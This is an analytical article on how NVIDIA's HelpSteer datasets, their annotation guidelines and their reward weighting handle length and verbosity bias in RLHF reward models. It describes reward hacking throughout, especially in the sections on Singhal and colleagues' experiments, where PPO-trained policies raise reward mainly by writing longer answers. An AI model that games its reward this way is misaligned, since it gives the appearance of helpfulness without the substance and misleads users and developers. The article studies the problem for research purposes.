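# Verbosity, complexity and length bias in Zhilin Wang's HelpSteer ratings

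## Why a single helpfulness score can reward length

HelpSteer is a series of open datasets in which people score chatbot responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. The chip maker NVIDIA released the first in 2023 and its successor, HelpSteer2, in 2024. Zhilin Wang, whom NVIDIA's author page lists as a senior applied scientist, is the first author of the papers behind both. In the first dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A good answer can be plain or technical, short or long, but the dataset scores complexity and verbosity partly because the usual training method tends to make models wordy when people judge only overall helpfulness.

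That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe its standard form in three stages. People first write examples of good answers, and developers fine-tune a language model to imitate them. People then rank several outputs for the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs that people ranked higher. In the last stage the language model (the policy, in the terms of reinforcement learning) writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model stands in for people throughout this stage. PPO maximizes

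$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and *R* the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty, with strength λ, that grows as the policy drifts away from the fine-tuned model it started as.

This expression has no term for what people would think of *y*. If the reward model overrates some feature of a response, the policy can raise its score by producing more of that feature, and PPO reinforces the change just as it would a real improvement. When the measured reward rises without the quality it is meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking. Length bias, the tendency of a reward model to score longer responses higher than their quality warrants, allows one of the simplest forms of reward hacking.

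### Training on pairs and training on ratings

Preference data usually come in pairs. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the response *y⁺* to the response *y⁻*:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x,y^+)}{\exp R(x,y^+) + \exp R(x,y^-)}$$

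Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs, which comes to

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses get equal scores, 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding a constant to the scores of every response to a given prompt leaves it unchanged. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a response that scores 4 on one prompt therefore need not be better than a response that scores 2 on another.

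The alternative is to have annotators put a number on each response and to train a regression reward model to predict the number. HelpSteer2's reward models minimize the squared error,

$$L_{\mathrm{SE}} = \big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

where *s* is the human rating. They do so for all five attributes at once. A prediction that misses by one point costs 1, and a miss of two points costs 4. Scores of this kind stay on the annotators' scale and can be compared across prompts. As for accuracy, there is little to choose between the methods. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares the best version of each on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, and reports 92.7 and 93.0.

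### How length gets into the score

Longer answers have more room for relevant facts and examples, and people prefer them somewhat more often. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback with language models, Dubois and colleagues found that human annotators preferred the longer output 62% of the time, and simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. Some of the longer answers that people preferred really were better, while others only looked better. If annotators give only an overall judgement, whether as a choice or as a number, there is no way to tell which were which.

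A reward model can use the pattern without understanding the subject. If a model sees only which of two responses is longer, and people choose the longer one in 62% of pairs, it minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer response log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49 points, higher. This lowers the average loss only from 0.69 to 0.66, but the reduction is easy to achieve because length is much easier to detect than correctness. Squared error on a single helpfulness rating has the same weakness. When a model can tell responses apart only by length, it minimizes the error by predicting the average rating for each length, so it predicts higher ratings for long responses if they earn higher ratings on average.

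In the human data, people tended to choose the longer output, but they chose the shorter one in 38% of cases. The reward model can turn this tendency into a bonus that applies to every longer response, whether or not the extra words add information. PPO reinforces whatever earns the bonus, and extra sentences are easier to produce than extra facts, so the policy's responses grow longer. They may reach lengths that were rare in the training data, where the reward model's scores are based on few human judgements.

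### The early evidence

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) carried out the most direct early test of this account in *A Long Way to Go*. They ran PPO on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, using three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, pairs of technical answers were ranked by their upvotes on the Stack Exchange forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one under instructions to be unhelpful, so no person had to choose between them. Lengths in the table are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

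| Results of Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean output length before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
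| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A slight human preference for longer answers can become a strong correlation between reward and length. In the WebGPT data, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among eight responses to the same prompt. To see how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped outputs into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82, but the gain at equal length was only 0.02. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, which they suggest is partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

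They then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, which peaks when a response reaches a target length *L* (156 tokens on WebGPT) and does not depend on content. When AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's, the policies trained on the formula did about as well as those trained on the learned reward.

Singhal and colleagues grant that their judges may have a length bias, but a preference for long answers cannot fully explain the formula's win rate. When they drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the policy trained on the formula, yet won only 48% of comparisons. When they removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. They guess that the penalty discourages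 padding by repetition, so a policy rewarded for length has to write something more descriptive. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that judges favor length alone, but much stronger evidence that the learned reward models did little beyond encouraging longer answers.

Attempts to remove the length effect during PPO had limited success. A stronger drift penalty, an explicit penalty on length and the exclusion of long outputs all lowered the reward or stopped it from rising, and wherever training worked, the responses were still longer than the starting model's. Singhal and colleagues also changed the data, discarding pairs until the preferred response was shorter as often as it was longer. On WebGPT, this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On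 RLCD, the correlation barely changed, remaining at 0.62. Balancing clearly helped only on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.

Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through several passes of training. On most pairs, the reward models never became confident either way. Where they did become confident, the longer response was largely the preferred one, and their confident mistakes came mostly from scoring the longer response higher. The models seem to have learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs, which may explain why the bias outlasts balanced data.

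These experiments used small models and simulated judges, and only WebGPT contains direct human comparisons. Singhal and colleagues also concede that optimizing for length may be legitimate where longer answers bring more information, but they object that PPO improved so little else.

### What HelpSteer was meant to fix

Wang and colleagues cite *A Long Way to Go* and *AlpacaFarm* on the danger of "prioritizing length over substance". They also object that most open datasets recorded which response a person preferred but not why. They call such data "black-box" and consider relying on it "intellectually unsatisfying" and wasteful of data and computing power. The conference version of *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds that a reward model trained to predict a binary verdict on helpfulness can pick up a spurious correlation with response length, and that ratings on several attributes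 should make this less likely.

In *SteerLM*, an earlier NVIDIA paper, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) present an alternative to RLHF. They objected that RLHF treats human preference as one-dimensional, and they trained a model to write responses that match requested scores on several attributes. The scores came from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourcing project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations. The volunteers used five-point scales for quality, creativity, humor, helpfulness, violence and rudeness. The project's guidelines asked for concise replies, but Kilcher and colleagues list no scale for recording that a reply was too long.

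SteerLM's larger model was wordy, averaging 1,906 characters per answer against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. Dong and colleagues noted that GPT-4, their automatic judge, tends to prefer longer responses. They thought this distorted the results only slightly, because the model led its nearest rival by 74 points on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess) with GPT-4 as judge and by 59 points with human judges. This is weak evidence, because the margins of error were close to 90 points either way and human judges may also favor length.

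Before HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues had trained models on Open Assistant. Most responses were helpful, but some contained factual errors, were incoherent, oversimplified or ran too long. Results were also poor on rewriting, summarization, classification, extraction and answering questions from a supplied text. The team suspected that volunteers had found the long prompts for these tasks unappealing. They also doubted the attributes the volunteers had rated. They considered quality, creativity and humor the ones relevant to helpfulness, with quality the closest to an overall score. But creativity helps in a story and not in a classification task, and humor can hurt formal business writing. In the Open Assistant data, the correlation with quality was only 0.34 for creativity and −0.10 for humor.

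The four attributes that HelpSteer put beside helpfulness match the four complaints. Correctness means that a response includes all the pertinent facts and no errors, and coherence means that it is consistent and clear; Wang and colleagues consider both essential if users are to trust a model on any task. They had precedents here, since earlier work on summarization had judged summaries by accuracy, coverage and coherence. Complexity stands for intellectual depth, whether anyone competent in the language could have written the response or only an expert, and the paper's reason for including it is that "people tend to trust experts more". Verbosity is the amount of detail. (The annotators' instructions define complexity and verbosity somewhat differently.)

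Wang and colleagues chose verbosity as a component of helpfulness because earlier work had found that it correlates positively with human preferences, perhaps because longer responses contain more relevant information. This reason is odd, since reward models had been using the same correlation as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues had also listed excessive verbosity among the faults of their earlier models, and their abstract warns of models that prefer long but unhelpful responses. The reason for complexity has a similar flaw, since people's trust in experts explains why they might like an answer that sounds learned, but not why that answer would be better. Wang and colleagues did not treat either attribute as a fault to be penalized, and held that the right amount of each depends on the reader: a beginner may need simpler language than an expert, and an executive and an engineer may want the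 same question answered at different lengths.

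## What annotators were told, and what their ratings show

NVIDIA hired its annotators, all in the United States, through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. About 200 people rated the first dataset, after taking an English test, a training course and an exam in which they scored 35 sample responses. About 1,000 people rated HelpSteer2. Both groups used written guidelines that define the five attributes and describe each score from 0 to 4. Wang and colleagues changed these definitions little between the two datasets.

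Helpfulness is the overall judgement. A response earns a 4 if it fully meets the spirit of the request and a 0 if it misses the point. It earns a 4 for correctness only if it contains nothing false or misleading and leaves out no necessary detail. A fully coherent response is clear, doesn't contradict itself, and contains no redundant or repeated information. A higher score is always better on these three scales, while the other two, complexity and verbosity, only describe the response.

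| Score | Verbosity | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Succinct: as concise as possible, with nothing beyond the request | Basic: children can understand all of it |
| 1 | Pretty short: could still lose some words or details | Simple: may require some elementary or middle school education |
| 2 | Average length: adequate for a full response, neither wordy nor concise | Intermediate: people who finished high school can probably follow it |
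| 3 | Moderately long: could still grow before it is fully detailed or rambling | Advanced: a student majoring in the subject could have written it, but an average adult could not |
| 4 | Verbose: particularly long, wordy or detailed for the prompt | Expert: a specialist could have written it, in technical or elevated language |

Annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. They also judge the response as a whole, so a very long list usually counts as verbose even if every item is brief.

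### How the scales apply to real answers

One of the HelpSteer2 examples is a yes-or-no question. The prompt gives a paragraph about a song by the British band Rudimental and asks whether it contains any religious comments. Wang and colleagues showed annotators two answers with these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
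| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The second answer has only eight words, but it gets the middle score for verbosity because one word would have been enough. In another example, a 28-word answer gets only a 1. It just recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance, but the prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, which calls for a longer answer.

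The full sentence also loses a point for helpfulness, and the guidelines give no reason. It may lose the point for its extra words, or for not answering a "Yes or No" prompt with one of those two words. An annotator would more likely infer the first reason, because an answer that ignores an instruction should also lose points for correctness, and this one gets full marks. If so, annotators who followed the example gave longer answers lower helpfulness ratings for needless words, which is the opposite of the usual length bias.

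### Where the attributes overlap

A response can get a 4 for verbosity because it repeats itself or because it contains "rich and insightful detail". The verbosity score therefore measures length, and the other attributes measure quality. A long answer should lose points for coherence if it repeats itself, and a short one should get a lower correctness score if it omits something the user needed. A long answer that needs all its detail can score highly on every attribute. In principle, a reward model can use these combinations of scores to distinguish length from quality.

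In practice the division is less clear. The general definition of coherence rules out repetition, and HelpSteer2 added a checkbox for repetition, but the descriptions of the individual scores mention only faults such as confusing wording, contradictions and run-on sentences. An annotator who relied on those descriptions could give a clear but repetitive answer a 4 for coherence. HelpSteer2 put its checkbox for irrelevant material under correctness.

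The larger overlap is between correctness and length. Correctness includes completeness, and a longer answer is more likely to cover everything the prompt requires. In the first dataset's guidelines, Wang and colleagues use the example of a task that calls for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that only copies the passage's opening sentence gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Such penalties are reasonable, but they make correctness scores partly reflect length, so a reward that leaves out verbosity can still favor longer answers.

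The introduction to the 2023 paper defines complexity as "intellectual depth", but the guidelines define it by vocabulary and sentence structure. A shallow answer full of jargon should score higher than an expert's plain explanation of a difficult idea under the guidelines, but lower under the introduction's definition. The scale also mixes two criteria, since the lower scores depend on who could understand the response and the top two depend largely on who could have written it.

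The second sample answer to the eczema prompt is a list of 20 items that breaks off in the middle of a drug name. It gets a 4 for complexity, although much of its advice is as simple as taking short baths. Presumably it counts as "expert" because it names creams such as pramoxine hydrochloride. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which covers a later dataset, defines the top score by the expertise a reader needs to understand the response. The complexity ratings are therefore better read as a measure of reading difficulty than of depth.

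### How far annotators agreed

In the first dataset, a single annotator scored each response, independently of the other responses to the same prompt, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. For HelpSteer2, at least three people scored each response, and each rated both responses to a prompt one after the other. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the response. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most, and dropped about 10% of the samples because the helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. Across all stages, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. The final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts.

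They measured agreement with the quadratic weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which amounts to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between two annotators' scores}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

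| Agreement in HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer instructions and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The gap in kappa between verbosity (0.548) and helpfulness (0.791) is partly due to the narrower range of verbosity scores, so it exaggerates how much more verbosity is a matter of opinion. Kappa compares disagreement with the overall spread of scores, and the standard deviation was 0.76 for verbosity and 1.27 for helpfulness. These figures suggest that two annotators typically differed by somewhat less than one point on either scale. The final filter also contributed to the gap. It used only the helpfulness scores, so it raised agreement on helpfulness and correctness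 but hardly affected verbosity.

The filter may have removed some of the evidence about length. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used all the HelpSteer2 annotations, including those left out of the public release. They inferred each annotator's preference from their helpfulness scores for the two responses, and agreement on these preferences was only 0.389. Leaving aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs.

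Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of these pairs and traced 44% of the disagreements at least partly to verbosity, more than to any other cause. Formatting played a part in 32%, errors in 24% and complexity in 10%. Some people wanted more detail and others less. Averaging their scores hides such differences, and discarding the widest disagreements may remove others.

### What changed between the two datasets

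The main evidence that HelpSteer2 weakened the link between length and perceived quality is a set of correlations with helpfulness. Pearson's correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relation with the other.

| | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 |
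|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Response length in characters | 0.1951 | 0.0845 | 497 | 1,493 |

Verbosity accounted for about 6.5% of the variation in helpfulness in the first dataset and 0.4% in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity and verbosity influenced annotators' helpfulness ratings less in the second dataset. They consider this good for training, because a reward model can learn from the data that complex or wordy writing adds little to helpfulness.

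Even in the first dataset, verbosity added very little to the prediction of helpfulness once correctness was known. Wang and colleagues ran a regression that predicted helpfulness from the other four attributes, and it explained 73.0% of the variance. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (0.8525²), so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add only about 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe the regression as a comprehensive account of what makes responses helpful and report that each attribute made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution can be statistically significant. The ratings are good evidence that people found correct and complete answers helpful, but much weaker evidence that helpfulness divides into four substantial parts.

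The fall in the verbosity correlation is real, but it could have happened without any change in how annotators judged length, because the responses also changed. One 43-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses in the first dataset. HelpSteer2's responses came from several generations of NVIDIA models, from the open model Mixtral and, in 5.9% of cases, from people, and were three times as long on average. If most answers are terse, a little more detail often makes them more complete, but if most are already fuller, the same addition may be padding. If helpfulness were 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2 as verbosity rose from 0 to 4, the correlation would be zero even though verbosity mattered a great deal.

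Wang and colleagues also used SteerLM to generate some of the HelpSteer2 responses with randomly chosen attribute scores, to vary their style. If the requested verbosity is random, wordiness and quality will tend to be less correlated in the data, whatever annotators think of wordiness. The team explains coherence's weaker correlation with helpfulness in a similar way, attributing it to the stronger models, which wrote coherently nearly all the time, and not to any change in what annotators valued.

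The prompts also differed. Those in the first dataset averaged 2,492 characters, because many included a text to summarize, rewrite or search for information. HelpSteer2's prompts averaged 713 characters, and about 29% had more than one turn. Over 95% came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The annotation procedure changed too, from one independent rating to an average of three ratings by people who had seen both responses.

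Averaging reduces random error, which may partly explain why correctness now correlates more strongly with helpfulness. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the low correlation for verbosity. Given the published agreement, correcting for the remaining noise would raise that correlation only from 0.060 to about 0.07.

A more basic difficulty is that these correlations pool responses to different prompts. Suppose two answers to an easy question score 1 and 2 for verbosity and 3 and 4 for helpfulness, while two answers to a hard question score 3 and 4 for verbosity and 1 and 2 for helpfulness. The longer answer is better both times, but the correlation across all four is −0.6. Rating verbosity relative to the prompt should reduce this problem but cannot remove it, and the character counts are not adjusted for the prompt. RLHF depends on which of several possible responses to the same prompt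 earns the higher reward, and the pooled figures do not show how length affects that comparison.

### Choosing between two responses

After rating both HelpSteer2 responses, annotators chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. *HelpSteer2-Preference* contains these choices, written justifications for them and a separate set of guidelines. Agreement was 0.489 on the raw choices and 0.878 after the team removed outliers, wide disagreements and pairs with no overall preference. The strength of the preference closely matched the difference in the earlier helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90.

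Under the preference guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators should penalize unnecessary verbosity and irrelevant extra information. But this penalty comes under clarity, the last of four criteria, after instruction following, correctness and formatting. Annotators should prefer the shorter response only if the two are tied on all four.

This may do little to restrain length, as one of the examples shows. Two answers cover photosynthesis, the effects of light intensity and how plants adapt. One has about 250 words, with numbered stages and bullet points, and the other has about 120 words in plain paragraphs. According to the justification, both are correct, but the longer one is slightly better because of its style and formatting and because it gives "additional facts about photosynthesis". In a second example, about renewable energy, the slightly longer answer is again preferred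 for its additional information. In a third, the shorter answer is preferred, but only because the longer one gets facts wrong and uses capital letters where the prompt required lower case.

These verdicts are defensible, since people who ask for an explanation may want the extra facts. But they show that an annotator could follow the guidelines faithfully and still often choose the longer answer. Wang and colleagues were more explicit in the 2025 guidelines, which told annotators that the verbosity rating should usually have no direct effect on the choice, because both short and long answers can be good. Annotators were instead to penalize irrelevant detail under coherence and missing information under correctness. If two answers tied, they were still to choose the shorter one.

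How often annotators considered length is uncertain. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that 4.0% of the justifications contain a word related to verbosity, such as "concise" or "detailed", and 0.6% contain a word related to complexity. When a language model classified the same justifications, the shares were 23.6% and 8.0%. Wang and colleagues later applied the same keyword list to the HelpSteer2 justifications and reported 46.5% for verbosity and 17.1% for complexity, but did not explain why these figures differed from the earlier ones.

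The original keyword count looks too low, because the average justification was about 100 words long and the list includes words as common as "detail" and "long". Annotators probably mentioned length in at least a quarter of the justifications, but we can't tell from any of these counts which way it affected their choice, because the keyword totals combine praise for concise answers with praise for detailed ones.

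## How the ratings were turned into a reward

Each HelpSteer2 response has five scores, but an algorithm such as PPO needs a single number to maximize, so someone has to decide how much each attribute counts. Complexity and verbosity are hard to weight because they describe a response without judging its quality. Wang and colleagues used them as settings when generating text, left them out of the reward when training policies, and gave them weights when testing reward models on a benchmark.

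### Five outputs from one model

A language model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers. Wang and colleagues took this representation at the token that ends a response and added a linear layer that turns it into five predictions, one for each attribute. If *h* is the representation, the prediction for attribute *k* is

$$r_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* and also adjusts the model that produces *h*. They built one reward model on Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, and another on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, with 340 billion.

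Any weighted sum of the five predictions is also a linear function of *h*. Once the developers fix the weights, they therefore train the policy on a single score, as they would with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. The extra attributes can affect that score only through the weights or by changing *h* during the reward model's training.

### Verbosity as a setting

SteerLM doesn't need to weight the attributes because the user requests a score for each one. In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict the attributes and used it to label the Open Assistant conversations. They then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write each response given the prompt and the response's labels. The user of the finished model supplies the labels that the desired answer would have.

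For their main results, the researchers requested a 4, the top of the scale, on all five HelpSteer attributes. These included verbosity, even though the project was meant to stop models from favoring length. The answers averaged 1,193 characters on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10. A model fine-tuned on the same conversations without labels averaged 604 characters.

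Raising the verbosity setting increased the mean response length from 422 to 1,125 characters. The complexity setting had much less effect, raising the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 in US school grades.

Wang and colleagues also retrained the model, leaving out one attribute each time. The table includes TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of how much probability a model gives to the true answers.

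| Labels used in training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Without helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 1,086 |
| Without correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 1,175 |
| Without coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 1,170 |
| Without complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 1,143 |
| Without verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 1,022 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that every attribute contributes to helpfulness. The evidence for verbosity is ambiguous, because removing its labels also shortened the answers by 14%, and GPT-4, which judged them, tends to rate longer answers higher. This bias can't fully explain the result, since the TruthfulQA score fell too and that test involves no written answers. But it is hard to see why removing verbosity labels should make a model less truthful than removing correctness labels does. The differences may partly reflect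 chance variation between training runs, or a general benefit from having more labels.

In 2024 Wang and colleagues changed the settings to suit HelpSteer2's longer responses. They found that requesting a 2 for both complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting a 4, and they kept the other three attributes at 4. In the model card for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, the larger of the two reward models, NVIDIA suggests the same labels for conversations that have no ratings and advises users to adjust them if needed.

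The original SteerLM did not check whether a response matched the requested scores. SteerLM 2.0, which the team introduced with HelpSteer2, uses the reward model for this. It trains the policy towards the distribution

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

where *a* is the set of requested scores. The last factor is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model would write the response *y*, and the one before it is the probability that *y* has the requested scores. The reward model predicts a number and not a probability, so the team spread each prediction over the neighboring scores. For a prediction in the middle of the scale, the spread has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

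If the user requests a 2 for verbosity, this method penalizes answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. A weighted sum can't do both because, when the other scores are equal, a negative weight on verbosity always gives the tersest answer the highest reward, and a positive weight gives it to the wordiest.

### The goodness score

For training methods that need a single reward, Wang and colleagues left out complexity and verbosity and used what they called the goodness score:

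$$G = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

A response with full marks on all three attributes scores 7.6.

Wang's team first used the reward model in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning. An initial round used 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, with the more helpful response in each as the better one. The policy then wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. The 70-billion-parameter reward model scored them, and the responses to each prompt with the highest and lowest goodness scores formed a new pair for further training.

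PPO used the goodness score directly as the reward, except that the team first subtracted the average score for HelpSteer2's responses and divided by the standard deviation. This changes the size of the reward but not the ranking of responses.

### Weights from a benchmark

When they tested the reward models on RewardBench, however, they put complexity and verbosity back in.

| Weights | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
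|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness score | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| RewardBench, 70-billion model | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| RewardBench, 340-billion model | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

(The June 2024 version of the paper has a misprint in the last row, with "0, 3" for the helpfulness weight. The conference version has 0.3.)

Wang and colleagues chose the weights by searching in steps of 0.01 for the combination that most often scored RewardBench's better responses above its worse ones. They reported accuracy on the same benchmark, so the results partly reflect the tuning. The goodness score uses the first three weights of the 70-billion-parameter model's formula, and they don't explain why they dropped the other two. Dropping them was probably prudent, because a policy trained on the full formula could have raised its reward by using more jargon or leaving out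 useful detail.

The exact weights matter little. For the larger model, restricting the search to whole-number weights lowered the score by only 0.2%, and using the helpfulness output alone lowered it by 1.0%. Because very different weights do almost equally well, the larger weight on complexity in the last row of the table doesn't show that complexity matters more than helpfulness.

The table shows the formulas applied to the annotators' ratings of the guidelines' sample answers, so these are the scores that a perfectly accurate reward model would produce.

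| Sample answer | Goodness score | RewardBench, 70-billion model | RewardBench, 340-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" to the yes-or-no question | 7.60 | 7.60 | 6.00 |
| Full sentence to the same question | 6.95 | 6.70 | 5.51 |
| Long eczema list that breaks off | 6.15 | 6.75 | 5.52 |
| Spiritual advice about eczema | 2.00 | 2.70 | 2.29 |

The goodness score has no verbosity term, yet it puts "No" 0.65 points ahead of the full sentence, entirely because the sentence lost one point of helpfulness. The 70-billion-parameter model's RewardBench weights widen the gap to 0.90. They subtract 0.8 from the sentence's score for its two extra points of verbosity, which is as much as one point of correctness adds, and they add 0.55 for its one extra point of complexity.

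Complexity can cancel this apparently strong penalty on long answers. A response that gains a point for both complexity and verbosity scores 0.15 higher. The eczema list has top marks for both, so the two terms together add 0.6 to its score. It ends up just above the full sentence, although the sentence is correct and the list is unfinished. The sentence is clearly ahead on the goodness score. RewardBench never compares answers to different prompts, so a search on it does not guard against this kind of result.

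A fixed weight also gives a point of verbosity the same effect on every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a reward model called ArmoRM that also predicts separate ratings, including verbosity, but a second, small network sets the weight of each one according to context. In principle, extra detail could then count for more in a tutorial than in a reply to a yes-or-no question. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.8 on RewardBench in mid-2024, against 88.8 for the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexible weights, because ArmoRM was also trained on ratings generated by GPT-4.

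### Does predicting verbosity separate it from quality?

In the June 2024 version of the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues argued that predicting verbosity lets a reward model "disambiguate" it from quality, even when the reward leaves verbosity out. The conference version omits this passage.

The argument doesn't hold in general. Suppose that annotators' helpfulness scores follow

$$s = q + bv + e$$

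where *q* is the response's real quality, *v* its verbosity, *b* the undeserved bonus for each point of verbosity and *e* random error. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average score, *q* + *bv*. Predicting verbosity as well adds another term to the loss, but the best prediction of helpfulness stays the same, bonus included.

Suppose two answers both deserve a 3 for helpfulness, but one has a verbosity score of 1 and the other a 3. If annotators add a quarter of a point to helpfulness for each point of verbosity, they rate the answers 3.25 and 3.75. A reward model that predicted both attributes perfectly would still put the wordier answer half a point ahead on helpfulness. That half point would add 0.325 to its goodness score, which has no verbosity term to offset it.

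Because verbosity is predicted separately, someone who knew *b* could correct the predicted helpfulness by subtracting *b* times the predicted verbosity. The RewardBench formula also subtracts an amount for verbosity, but that amount came from a search for the best fit to the benchmark, so it may not equal the annotators' bias.

With limited data, learning to predict verbosity might still improve the shared representation *h* by helping the model tell a detailed answer from a correct one. It might also make length easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect. If HelpSteer2's reward models have little length bias, the more likely reason is that the helpfulness ratings were only weakly correlated with verbosity.

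Researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland took a more forceful approach in *ODIN* (2024). Their reward model also has separate outputs on a shared representation, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which response people preferred. An additional loss pushes the outputs apart:

$$L_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

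Here *r*<sub>Q</sub> and *r*<sub>L</sub> are the quality and length outputs, ℓ is the number of tokens and ρ is Pearson's correlation. The loss is lowest when the length output tracks length perfectly and the quality output is uncorrelated with length. Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. The developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output. HelpSteer2's training has no comparable term to stop the helpfulness output from tracking length.

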